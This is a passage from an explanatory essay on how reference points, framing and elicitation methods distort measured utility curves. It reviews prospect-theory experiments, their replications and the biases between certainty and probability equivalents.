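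Baillon and colleagues tried to infer the zero from people's choices. They gave 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova 70 choices between gambles. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real, with payoffs of up to a week's average salary. The researchers then estimated which of six rules best described each person. About 30% seemed to count from the status quo, and another 30% from the highest amount they could guarantee themselves. If the lowest payoff is $0 in one gamble and $25 in the other, a person following the guaranteed-amount rule counts from $25. When one option is a sure amount, that amount can easily become the zero, which matters when choosing an elicitation method.

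Another 20% compared each possible result of a gamble with the other results it might have produced, and only 6% used the gamble's average payoff. The other two rules were to use the lower of the two top prizes (about 10%) or the most likely payoff (about 1%).

Every gamble paid something, so people who measured outcomes from the status quo could not experience any of them as a loss. The experiment shows that their choices can be explained without a zero among the payoffs, but it cannot show how they would have reacted to losing their own money.

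Other people can also influence the zero. Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, compared the status quo, the average amount that participants' peers expected to earn, and the experimenter's stated expectation. The status quo was the most common reference point, and the experimenter's figure came second. An analyst who casually mentions what a project "should" earn could have the same effect. The zero also varies between groups. Levy, Ru and Tymula (2024), in *The gender reference point gap*, found that men and women in a representative sample had different reference points, and found some evidence that shared experience closes the gap.

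The newest evidence suggests a larger role for expectations than Baillon and colleagues found. For *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,524 people in total. In one, participants decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The researchers varied only the chances of receiving $20 or nothing, which should not affect the effort of someone who measures gains and losses from the status quo.

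People chose to do about 26% more work when the $20 was likely. This makes sense if they had begun to expect more money, so that a small piece-rate payment would feel like a loss. The effect was larger for people whose earlier choices had shown more loss aversion. About a quarter of the participants were gain-seeking, meaning that they gave gains more weight than equal losses. The theory predicts that they should have worked less, but on average they worked slightly more. In the other experiment, where people could exchange one object for another, the gain-seeking participants responded in the opposite direction, as predicted.

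Campos-Mercade and colleagues argue that earlier tests gave mixed results because they assumed that everyone was loss averse. That assumption cannot fully explain the disagreement with Baillon and colleagues, who estimated loss aversion separately for each person. The tasks may matter more. Participants in Moldova chose between gambles they had just seen, while the transcribers decided how hard to work for pay they might not receive.

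For an analyst, differences between people matter at least as much as the average. If he assumes every client counts losses double, he will get the direction wrong for some of them. Measuring a client's loss aversion with a few small bets may not help much. Among the transcribers, loss aversion in lottery choices had a correlation of only 0.09 with loss aversion in choices about work, and did not predict how they responded to the change in expectations.

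## Do people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently?

Problems 11 and 12 in Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) come close to a direct test of Raiffa's claim. In Problem 11, people imagined that they had just received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000 or nothing. In Problem 12, a different group imagined that they had received 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli household had a net income of about 3,000 a month.

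To compare the final positions, let w be what a person owned before the bonus.

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 11 | w + 1,000 + 500 = w + 1,500 | w + 1,000 + 1,000 = w + 2,000, or w + 1,000 |
| Problem 12 | w + 2,000 − 500 = w + 1,500 | w + 2,000, or w + 2,000 − 1,000 = w + 1,000 |

Someone who adds the bonus to every outcome therefore faces the same choice in both problems. But only 16% of the first group, who saw Problem 11, took the gamble, compared with 69% of the second group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording must have changed the choices of at least 53% of people.

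Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people ignore whatever the options have in common. Both options include the bonus, so people leave it out of the comparison. They then see a choice between gains in Problem 11, where the value function favours caution, and a choice between losses in Problem 12, where it favours risk-taking.

The respondents answered anonymously, and the researchers told them that there were no correct answers. Nobody received a bonus or risked any money. Both the gains and the losses were imaginary, so anyone who thinks this made people reckless with losses would have to explain why it affected losses more than gains.

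A more important limitation for an analyst is that both problems describe outcomes as increments. Raiffa and Schlaifer would have asked someone with $50,000 to choose between ending with $51,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $51,000 or $52,000. Problems 11 and 12 are good evidence that changing the reference point can reverse a choice, but they don't show how people would answer this third version.

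### Lives saved and lives lost

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example is about lives rather than money. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure programme.

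Another group of 155 people read about the same disease, but the outcomes were described as deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

The lives problem is further from utility elicitation than Problems 11 and 12 because it doesn't involve anyone's assets. People answering questions about money may choose differently because they forget or misjudge what they own, but that can't explain the answers here, since everyone who reads the problem knows that 600 lives are at stake. The main difference between the versions is whether the reader counts up from everyone dying or down from everyone surviving.

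### How well do the results replicate?

In the summer of 2019, an international team of researchers put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They scaled the amounts to local household incomes, and everyone answered all the questions in random order. In the combined data, most people again took the sure option in Problem 11 and the gamble in Problem 12. The difference between the two problems was statistically significant in every country. But 77% of the effects across all questions and countries were smaller than in 1979.

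Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, got a much less favourable result from about 1,800 Americans recruited online. In their main experiment, 346 people answered every question. Only 20.2% gambled in Problem 11 and 33.5% in Problem 12, so most chose the sure option both times. The gap between the problems was 13 percentage points, down from 53. They repeated the experiment with 199 more people to check that the order of the options on the screen did not matter, and the gap was about 10 points.

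Because the same people answered both problems, Millroth and colleagues could count how many switched. About 25% took the sure option in Problem 11 and the gamble in Problem 12, as prospect theory predicts. Together with the overall shares choosing each option, this implies that about 12% switched in the opposite direction and about 55% took the sure option both times. Many of the switches in either direction could have been careless or nearly random, so the wording probably affected fewer than 25% of people.

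The 55% who chose consistently may not have added the bonus to the outcomes. Millroth and colleagues suggest that people who are less comfortable with numbers often pick whichever option avoids the worst result. In Problem 11 the worst result is gaining nothing, and in Problem 12 it is losing 1,000, so this rule favours the sure option in both. An analyst might wrongly conclude from such consistent answers that the person was thinking about total assets.

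Whether a majority switches also depends heavily on the amounts. Millroth and colleagues note that if the gamble had paid somewhat more, more people would have taken it in both problems, and the majority might have switched as it did in 1979. The gap between the shares of people who gambled in each problem is therefore more informative than the majority choice. The evidence for a gap was modest. When the researchers included 85 people who had answered only Problem 11, the data were about 4.5 times as likely if the two shares differed as if they were equal.

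These 85 people make the result harder to interpret, because 40% of them gambled, twice the share among those who answered every question. Because of a faulty survey link, nobody answered Problem 12 on its own. The original experiment gave the two problems to separate groups, so the missing answers would have been the closest match to it.

The two replications had very different samples. In the international sample, 67% had been to university, while most of the Americans scored poorly on a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. The international team suggested that this might explain the disagreement, and it could explain some of it, because Millroth and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to show the effects that prospect theory attributes to decision weights. But numeracy had no clear effect on answers to Problems 11 and 12. The predicted switch occurred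 among 22% of people who got no numeracy questions right, 35% of those who got one right, 16% of those who got two, 32% of those who got three, and none of the eight people who got four.

The wording of the bonus may also have mattered. The international survey asked people to imagine that the researchers had given them the money "right now to play a game", which could make it feel more like a stake than part of their savings. Neither experiment tested this, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

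Both replications found the reflection effect less reliable than prospect theory might lead one to expect. This matters because Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of Problems 11 and 12 relies on people being cautious about gains and taking risks with losses. In the international study, three comparisons designed to test the effect failed in at least some countries, and all three involved chances of 25% or less. One compared a 20% chance of 4,000 with a 25% chance of 3,000. People were almost evenly divided whether the amounts were gains or losses, so they had little preference to reverse.

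Millroth and colleagues did not fully reproduce the reflection effect at any level of numeracy. In one comparison, people were even slightly more willing to take the riskier option with gains (38.5%) than with losses (28.2%). An analyst therefore cannot assume that describing outcomes as losses will make a particular client take more risks.

The most useful recent replication for problems like the one about lives is *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021). They recruited 1,119 people in China to repeat a 2010 experiment by Kühberger and Tanner, whose 558 participants were mostly from Germany, other parts of Europe and the United States. Everyone faced four environmental problems, such as a disease that threatened 12 species of fish, and read about either what would survive or what would be lost.

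The table gives the share of people who took the gamble in each experiment. "Gain wording" includes lives saved, and "loss wording" includes lives lost.

| Experiment | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problems 11 and 12: original | 16% | 69% |
| Problems 11 and 12: Millroth and colleagues, main experiment | 20% | 34% |
| Problems 11 and 12: Millroth and colleagues, repeat | 22% | 32% |
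| Lives problem: Tversky and Kahneman | 28% | 78% |
| Environmental problems: Kühberger and Tanner | 30% | 61% |
| Environmental problems: Zhou and colleagues | 44% | 65% |

More people took the gamble under the loss wording every time, but the gap was much larger in both original experiments than in the later ones. The size of the gap also depends on the topic. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it was 31 percentage points for a problem about contaminated drinking water but only 15 for one about an endangered forest.

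### Are the two versions really the same?

If two descriptions mean different things to the reader, choosing differently need not be inconsistent. In the first version of the lives problem, the sure programme's description mentions the 200 people who will be saved but leaves out the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 people will be saved. If she also reads "400 people will die" in the second version as at least 400, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second. She then has a good reason to switch, although Tversky and Kahneman thought it was easy to see that the two versions were "effectively identical".

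Kühberger and Tanner investigated incomplete descriptions by removing parts of the gamble. The usual description of the fish problem gives a one-third chance that all 12 species will survive and a two-thirds chance that none will. Some people instead read only about the one-third chance that all would survive. Others read only about the two-thirds chance that none would. The researchers shortened the loss wording in the same way. These were the results when Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment:

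| Parts of the gamble described | Took the gamble, gain wording | Took the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 44% | 65% |
| Only the outcome in which all survive (gain) or all die (loss) | 57% | 54% |
| Only the outcome in which none survive (gain) or none die (loss) | 31% | 76% |

Zhou and colleagues ran two more experiments, bringing the total to 2,917 people, and combined the results. They measured the effect of wording with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them. The effect was 0.46, which researchers usually call medium, when people read about both outcomes. It fell to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when the description left out the outcome in which none survive or none die. It rose to 1.16 when the description included only that outcome.

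Prospect theory has trouble explaining why people choose differently when the description of a gamble leaves out the outcome in which nobody is saved. That outcome has a value of zero when people count lives saved, so omitting it should not change the value of the gamble. Zhou and colleagues prefer fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people often reduce numbers to a simple gist. With the full description, people compare "some will survive" with "some will survive or none will", and the sure option seems safer. When the description omits the second possibility, both options become "some will survive", and people have no strong reason to prefer either.

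But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people fill in the missing part with something less extreme than the researchers intended. If a woman reads only that the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 12 species, she may assume that a few would survive otherwise, which makes the gamble look better than it does in the full description. If she reads only that it has a two-thirds chance of killing all 12, she may assume that some would die otherwise, which makes it look worse. The share of people choosing the gamble changed in the same way, rising from 44% to 57% under the gain wording and falling from 65% to 54% under the loss wording.

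The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not ask people what they thought would happen in the missing part. The researchers also shortened only the gamble and left the sure option incomplete, so they did not test whether people read "4 fish species will survive" as "at least 4".

Zhou and colleagues showed that the pattern is not limited to one set of numbers. In their second experiment, wording had a similar effect whether the chance of a gain was 25%, 47% or 72%, although an earlier meta-analysis had found that wording mattered more when that chance was large. They also warned against rejecting prospect theory because of their results, since people might have thought differently if they had faced only one choice.

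Problems 11 and 12 are less open to this objection. People rarely take a sure gain of 500 to mean at least 500, and the international survey stated both outcomes of each gamble. I would therefore give these problems more weight than the lives problem as evidence about utility questions, although they have fewer replications.

Even when a description is complete, its wording can suggest something more about the outcome. If a financial adviser describes a result as a loss of $500, his client may infer that she should have expected more, and she might reasonably be less satisfied than if he had called it a gain of $500 on a smaller starting amount. An experimenter can reduce this problem by telling people that a computer chose the wording at random, but a client knows that her adviser chose the wording himself.

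Someone might also reject the equivalence of Problems 11 and 12 for a more theoretical reason. If her utility depends on changes in wealth, as in Cox and Sadiraj's model of income, the problems are the same only if she counts the bonus as part of the change. If she considers the bonus already hers, she faces a gain in one problem and a loss in the other, so her choices can differ even if she understands both.

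Showing people both versions is a simple way to test whether they accept the equivalence. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who saw their conflicting answers to the lives problem were typically puzzled. After rereading it, they still wanted to be cautious when the wording was about lives saved and to take the risk when it was about lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. This suggests that many people accept the equivalence but are still drawn to both answers, which fits Raiffa's word "illusion" quite well. However, Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people reacted this way.

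### Adding the same amount to every outcome

Another kind of experiment adds a fixed amount to every outcome of two gambles and checks whether people's preference between them changes. Tversky and Kahneman did this when they added $70 to remove a possible loss. This changes the outcomes themselves, not just their wording, but a small addition should hardly matter to someone who cares only about total assets. John Payne, Dan Laughhunn and Roy Crum had used the same method in 1980 and found that shifting the outcomes relative to a target could reverse people's preferences.

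Something similar may happen at a racetrack. Tversky and Kahneman describe a man who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If he counts from his present position, he could lose $10. If he counts from the start of the day, he is choosing between a loss of $140 and a gamble that will either bring him back to zero or increase his loss to $150. Prospect theory predicts that he will find the bet more attractive if he counts from the start of the day. Tversky and Kahneman point out that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. This fits the prediction, although the people who stay for the last race may simply be keener gamblers.

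In the first experiment of Mittone and Papi's laboratory study *Do Losses Matter?* (2023), 181 people chose between safer and riskier lotteries that could produce gains or small losses. One safe lottery had an 80% chance of winning 7.60 points and a 20% chance of losing 0.40. One risky lottery had a 20% chance of winning 35 points and an 80% chance of losing 1.25. Both had an average payoff of 6 points, and each point was worth €0.35. The second experiment added the same number of points to every outcome so that nobody could lose.

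If a person counts losses double, the possible losses lower the value of the risky lottery from 6 points to 5, but lower the value of the safe one only to 5.92. Without losses, she values both at their average payoff and has no reason to prefer either. She should therefore be more likely to choose the safe lottery in the first experiment. But people who saw all the information at once chose similarly in both experiments.

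The result is evidence against a strong kink at zero for these stakes. It is only weak evidence about larger stakes, because 1.25 points was worth about 44 cents and people may not have thought of losing it as a real loss.

The way people looked up the information did affect their choices. Those who had to compare the lotteries one feature at a time, for instance both top prizes and then both bottom prizes, chose more safely than the others when losses were possible, but took more risks when all the outcomes were gains. Mittone and Papi suggest that this way of searching draws attention to the top prize and raises the reference point, so that smaller gains feel like losses. They devised this explanation after seeing the unexpected results, so it needs a separate test. An analyst who changes only the layout of a questionnaire could still shift the reference point.

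### How large is the effect in money?

Almost all of these experiments report the share of people who chose each option. An analyst needs to know how much the wording changes a certainty equivalent, which cannot be worked out from the share alone. As the econometrician Charles Manski has pointed out about framing experiments, many people may change their choice even if they have very little reason to prefer one option to the other.

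Suppose the amounts in Problem 11 are in dollars. For the woman with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the gamble would result in total wealth of $51,000 or $52,000, which gives a certainty equivalent of about $51,497.57. The sure option would leave her with $51,500, so she should prefer it, but by only $2.43. If everyone were like her, a slight dislike of the word "loss" could reverse the majority's choice.

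Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median values would have much stronger preferences. In Problem 11, she would value the gamble the same as a sure gain of about $374, so she would prefer the sure $500 by $126. In Problem 12, she would consider the gamble as bad as a sure loss of about $408, so she would prefer it to the sure $500 loss by $92. Including the bonus, her certainty equivalent for the gamble would be $1,374 above her original wealth in Problem 11 and $1,592 above it in Problem 12, a difference of nearly $220.

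The original shares are compatible with a small or a large effect in dollars. Suppose that people's certainty equivalents follow a bell curve, and that wording moves the whole curve without changing its spread. The average certainty equivalent must then be about one standard deviation below the sure amount for 16% to gamble in Problem 11, and about half a standard deviation above it for 69% to gamble in Problem 12. The wording therefore moved the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is $15 if the standard deviation is $10 and $300 if it is $200. The shares in Millroth and colleagues' main experiment imply a shift of only about 0.4 standard deviations, but the amount in dollars also depends on a spread that nobody measured.

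Zhou and colleagues' third experiment allows a rough comparison between the effect of the wording and the effect of improving the gamble. The sure option always saved the health of 10 children, while the gamble saved an average of 8, 10 or 12. Under the gain wording, the share who took the gamble rose only from 44% to 50% as the average rose from 8 to 12. Under the loss wording, it was 70% at both of those averages.

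Changing the wording moved the share by between 15 and 26 percentage points. Taken literally, this would mean that the wording mattered more to people than a 50% improvement in the gamble. More plausibly, people gave little attention to the numbers, in which case the shares are a poor guide to how much they valued either option.

Asking for certainty equivalents would measure the effect in dollars, although people may think about a gamble differently when they name an amount than when they choose. Tversky and Kahneman's $70 experiment came closest to doing this, because the students gave their answers in dollars, but it did not compare two descriptions of the same final positions.

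### The missing comparison

Experiments that state outcomes as total wealth are much harder to find. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1984 that people think in terms of gains and losses. They based this on introspection and on research into how people perceive changes in physical quantities, not on a comparison of answers to questions worded as total wealth and as gains and losses.

Even a simple experiment like this could be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers ask people with $50,000 to choose between $51,500 for certain and an even chance of $51,000 or $52,000, and half of them take the gamble. The participants might be weighing the totals carefully and finding the options almost equally good, as the woman with logarithmic utility would. Or the three totals might look so similar that they choose at random. Larger stakes would help separate these explanations, because someone with logarithmic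 utility should clearly prefer $60,000 for certain to an even chance of $40,000 or $80,000.

No study seems to have elicited whole utility curves from the same people in both wordings. Raiffa and Schlaifer's claim is about this comparison, so the evidence for it is indirect. To test it, researchers could agree on a list of assets with each person, ask the same questions on different days, once as total assets and once as gains and losses, and vary which came first. They would also need to repeat some questions in the same wording, because people often answer an identical question differently a week later. Only a difference between wordings larger than this inconsistency would be evidence of a zero illusion.

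## What else in the question changes the stated utility?

An analyst who follows Raiffa and Schlaifer's advice and states every amount as total assets still has to decide which number the person should supply, which gambles to use, and what situation to describe. Under expected utility theory, these decisions should not affect the curve, but Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982) found that they do. In *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, they demonstrated five sources of bias: the kind of answer the person gives, the probabilities and amounts in the gambles, the mixing of gains with losses, whether the person takes on a risk or passes it on, and the context.

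### Naming an amount or a probability

A standard utility question contains four numbers: a sure amount, a better prize, a worse prize, and the chance of the better prize. The analyst fixes three and asks for the fourth. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the analyst could ask for any of the four. Most ask for either the certainty equivalent or the probability equivalent.

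Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested whether people were consistent by using each person's answer to one kind of question to build a second kind. Suppose a woman says that an even chance of $40,000 or $60,000 is as good as a sure $48,000. The researchers would later offer her a sure $48,000 and ask what chance of $60,000, with $40,000 otherwise, would be equally good. To be consistent, she has to say 50%. They also asked the questions in the opposite order. Even someone who distorts probabilities should pass, as long as she distorts them the same way both times.

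People gave seriously inconsistent answers in all four of Hershey and Schoemaker's experiments. The size of the discrepancy depended on how cautious the person was at first and on whether the question involved gains or losses. Hershey and Schoemaker suggest that a person who sees a fixed sure amount takes it as her reference point. She then sees a gamble between two gains as a gamble between a gain and a loss, and loss aversion makes her more cautious.

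Take a sure $50,000 and a gamble that ends at $60,000 with probability p and at $40,000 otherwise. If she counts from the sure amount and gives losses double weight, the gamble is equally good when

p × 10,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

This makes p equal to 2/3, whereas someone with linear utility over total assets would answer 1/2. The analyst records the woman's answer as the utility of $50,000, on a scale from 0 at $40,000 to 1 at $60,000. With logarithmic utility, $50,000 would be at about 0.55 on that scale. To reach 2/3 with constant relative risk aversion, the analyst would need a coefficient of about 3.4. The question stated every amount as an asset position, but this wording did not prevent the error.

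A certainty question gives her no fixed sure amount to use as a reference point. In a model by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, the whole gamble can be the reference point. A sure $50,000 then falls $10,000 short of the $60,000 prize and exceeds the $40,000 prize by $10,000. With losses doubled, the sure amount has a value of ½(−20,000) + ½(10,000), or −5,000. The gamble compared with itself has the same value. She has a one-in-four chance of getting $60,000 while comparing it with $40,000, and a one-in-four chance of the reverse, which gives ¼(20,000) − ¼(40,000). Her certainty equivalent is therefore $50,000, as if she did not mind risk. When that $50,000 is used in a probability question, she asks for a 2/3 chance of the $60,000.

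The gap would be smaller if she measured gains and losses from her present wealth of $50,000 in the certainty question. She would then name $47,500, and if she used that amount as her reference point in the probability question, she would ask for a 55% chance instead of 50%. So the size of the inconsistency depends on her reference point in both questions.

In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) tested these predictions with 136 students in California. For one group, he fixed a gamble, such as an even chance of $30 or nothing, and raised the sure amount from row to row. For the other, he fixed a sure amount, such as $10, and raised the chance of winning $30. He called the options A and B, never mentioned owning or trading them, and paid each student for one randomly selected decision.

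The students who saw a fixed gamble were nearly risk neutral. Those who saw a fixed sure amount were much more cautious, and their odds of giving a risk-averse answer were 3.2 to 3.8 times as high. Sprenger's fitted model implies that a student offered a sure $14 would want about a 66% chance of $30 to give it up, although a 47% chance has the same average payoff. In that model, losses count about 2.2 times as much as equal gains once the direct value of the money is included. He found a similar pattern in data from another 76 people who had answered both kinds of question.

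Loss aversion may not be the whole explanation. A student who saw a fixed gamble could work out its average payoff once and compare every sure amount with it, but in the other task the average changed in every row. Sprenger provided calculators, which would have made this strategy easy. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found that 20 of 81 people answered the certainty questions with the gamble's average payoff.

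Wakker and Deneffe compared certainty and probability equivalents with a third method, the tradeoff method, which does not depend on how people weight probabilities. They used it to find outcomes that should have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for each person, then asked for probability equivalents of the same outcomes. The outcomes were hypothetical amounts of money and years of life.

| Utility from the tradeoff method | Average probability equivalent, money | Average probability equivalent, years of life |
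|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The probability equivalents were always too high, and the error was largest for the outcomes nearest the worst one. Certainty equivalents came much closer to the benchmark. For money, their difference from the benchmark was too small to distinguish from chance. For years of life, the certainty equivalents were 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, compared with 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 from the tradeoff method.

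Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people give extra attention to the quantity they have to state, so someone who states a probability would worry more about the chance of a bad result. Hershey and Schoemaker had considered a similar idea, along with anchoring, regret and other explanations, and concluded that none of these alone could explain their results. Their evidence favours a shift in the reference point, but several causes could act together.

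The difference between the methods also affects how much Fishburn and Kochenberger's collection of utility curves can show. They had found that 13 of 28 curves were convex below a target and concave above it, as prospect theory implies. Hershey and colleagues sorted the curves by elicitation method:

| Method | Convex below the target | Concave above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents | 16 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
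| Probability equivalents | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

These totals imply that at least 12 of the 13 curves with prospect theory's shape came from certainty equivalents. The comparison is across studies, and Grayson's oil prospectors supplied most of the curves from probability equivalents, so the difference could partly reflect their occupation. The reference-point explanation also fits only half of the pattern. It implies that probability questions should make people look cautious about both losses and gains. People did look cautious about losses, but most of these curves were convex for gains, which indicates risk seeking.

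### The chances and amounts in the gamble

An analyst who has chosen certainty equivalents must still choose the gambles. He could use even chances throughout, or ask directly about a 10% or 90% chance of the best outcome. Under expected utility, he would get points on the same curve either way.

Consider a woman with $50,000 who values money in proportion to its amount but gives probabilities the median weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. She treats a 10% chance of a gain as if it were about 19%, and a 50% chance as if it were 42%. Her certainty equivalent for a 10% chance of ending with $70,000 instead of $50,000 is about $53,730, so the analyst gives that amount a utility of 0.10.

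With the fractile method, he starts with an even chance of $50,000 or $70,000, which she values at about $58,410. He then asks about an even chance of $50,000 or $58,410. She values this at about $53,540, and he records a utility of 0.25 for that amount. Her attitude to money is the same in both interviews, yet he recorded a utility of only 0.10 for an amount $190 larger.

Eric Johnson and David Schkade's 1989 paper *Bias in Utility Assessments* reports that the size and direction of the bias in people's answers also depend on the probability in the gamble and the difference between its outcomes. An analyst therefore cannot correct every answer by the same amount.

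Small gambles are especially unreliable for measuring the curvature of utility over total assets, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. For someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the probability equivalent of a sure $14 against $30 or nothing is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the risk-neutral answer. Almost all of the extra 19 points in Sprenger's fitted model must therefore come from something other than this curvature. Wakker and Deneffe used amounts in the hundreds of thousands of guilders or marks to avoid the problem with small gambles.

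The stated utility can also depend on whether the gambles mix gains with losses. Suppose an analyst wants a utility curve from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $1,000. He could use gambles that span the whole range, or measure gains and losses separately and join the two curves. Hershey and colleagues found that these procedures gave different utilities.

When an analyst measures utility for gains and losses separately, each piece of the curve has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so he needs a way to put them on one scale. A woman who counts losses double but is otherwise indifferent to risk will give him two straight lines, one for gains and one for losses. If he assumes that the lines have the same slope, he will conclude that she does not mind risk. Her aversion to losses will appear in the curve only if at least one question combines a gain with a loss.

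### Taking on a risk, passing it on, or insuring against it

An analyst can ask for the most a person would pay for a gamble or the least she would accept for one she already owns. Under expected utility theory, these prices can differ because owning the gamble makes her richer, but the difference should usually be small. For an even chance of $20,000 or nothing, someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would pay at most about $9,010 and sell for at least about $9,161.

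The gap is only about 2%, and stating both questions in asset positions shows why it exists. The seller compares $59,161 with an even chance of $50,000 or $70,000, while the buyer compares $50,000 with an even chance of $40,990 or $60,990. Because these final positions differ, the two answers need not match exactly.

Experiments often find much larger gaps. Sprenger cites a survey of 50 studies in which the median ratio of average selling prices to average buying prices was 2.6. The survey covers many kinds of goods, so 2.6 is only a rough guide for gambles. He also cites an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which people asked for significantly more to sell an even chance of winning $20 than they later offered to buy it.

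Hershey and colleagues treated whether a person already owns the gamble as a separate source of bias, because she may prefer to leave things as they are. This preference makes her want to keep a gamble she owns and avoid one she doesn't. But the size of the effect depends on the procedure. Plott and Zeiler found virtually no gap between buying and selling prices for university mugs when they used neutral language and carefully explained the pricing procedure.

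Calling a sure loss the price of insurance can also change people's answers. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky described a study in which 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. When the researchers presented the $50 as the price of insurance against the same risk, only 35% refused to pay. The average loss from the gamble is also $50, so someone who cared only about average payoffs would be indifferent in both versions.

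In *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) likewise found that people were more cautious when a choice was described as insurance than when it was presented as a mathematically identical gamble. This may be because people see a premium as the price of protection, and a sure loss as money given up for nothing.

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that the description of premiums and benefits affected hypothetical insurance purchases, and gave examples suggesting that the same happens in real insurance markets. So an analyst can't assume that a realistic context will reveal a client's true attitude to risk. Describing a gamble as insurance may make the client more cautious, and describing the policy differently may change the client's level of caution again.

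### The pull of certainty

Both usual methods compare a gamble with a sure outcome. If people find certainty attractive in itself, they will reject gambles for a reason that the curvature of utility for money does not capture.

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances of winning by four, only 35% preferred a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory, dividing the chances by four divides the difference in expected utility by four, so it cannot change which option is better. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

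Wakker and Deneffe expected people's preference for certainty to make them seem too cautious in both certainty and probability questions. For the same reason, McCord and de Neufville had proposed in 1986 comparing two gambles instead. In *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2011), Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility performed well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of their participants.

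A preference for certainty cannot easily explain the gap Sprenger found between the two methods, because both tasks included sure amounts. If that preference were the main cause, the students who saw a fixed gamble should also have looked cautious.

Researchers now disagree about how much of the common ratio effect reflects real preferences. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that random error can produce it. Suppose a person with expected utility preferences chooses the sure option 80% of the time because she sometimes makes a mistake. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four also divides the difference in their expected utility by four, but may leave the error as large as before. With the logistic model, a common model of random error, she would then choose the scaled-down version of the sure option only 59% of the time. Her choices would change a lot even though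 her underlying preference stayed the same.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* avoids this problem by asking people for amounts. A participant might name the sure sum that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the prize that makes a 25% chance as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be equal. The paper reports that 900 online participants showed no systematic preference of the kind behind the common ratio effect.

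Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that random error can distort amounts too. For example, a woman's utility for a gain might be its square root, and her correct answer to both questions might be $100. If an error raises or lowers her utility by 1 when she values the sure option, she says $121 or $81, which average $101. When the chances are a quarter as large, the same error changes the utility of her stated prize by 4, so she says $196 or $36, which average $116.

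Error in this example makes certainty look attractive when it isn't, so it would not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no effect. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, under weaker assumptions about error, expected utility is compatible with a wide range of valuations, so a null result from valuations is less decisive than it appears.

They recommend checking whether the majority choice reverses. This test is harder to pass by accident, because ordinary error may bring a preference closer to an even split but should not reverse it. The example with 3,000 and 4,000 passes, because the share choosing the smaller prize fell from 80% to 35%. Of 143 studies in a recent survey, 78% found a common ratio effect by the usual test, but only 41% found one by the stricter test, and 7% found the reverse.

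When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the stricter test to McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, they found the effect and its reverse equally often, in 10% of cases each. Part of the reason may be that earlier experimenters had concentrated on gambles that tend to produce the effect. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of gambles and found patterns that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility could explain. Analysts still have no standard correction for the pull of certainty, and asking for stated amounts instead of choices may not remove the error.

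### Starting numbers and inherited errors

An analyst may suggest a probability before the person names one, for example by asking whether a 90% chance would be enough. The person may then settle on an answer too close to that suggestion, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Bias in Utility Assessments* reports that explicit anchors can change both the size and the direction of the bias.

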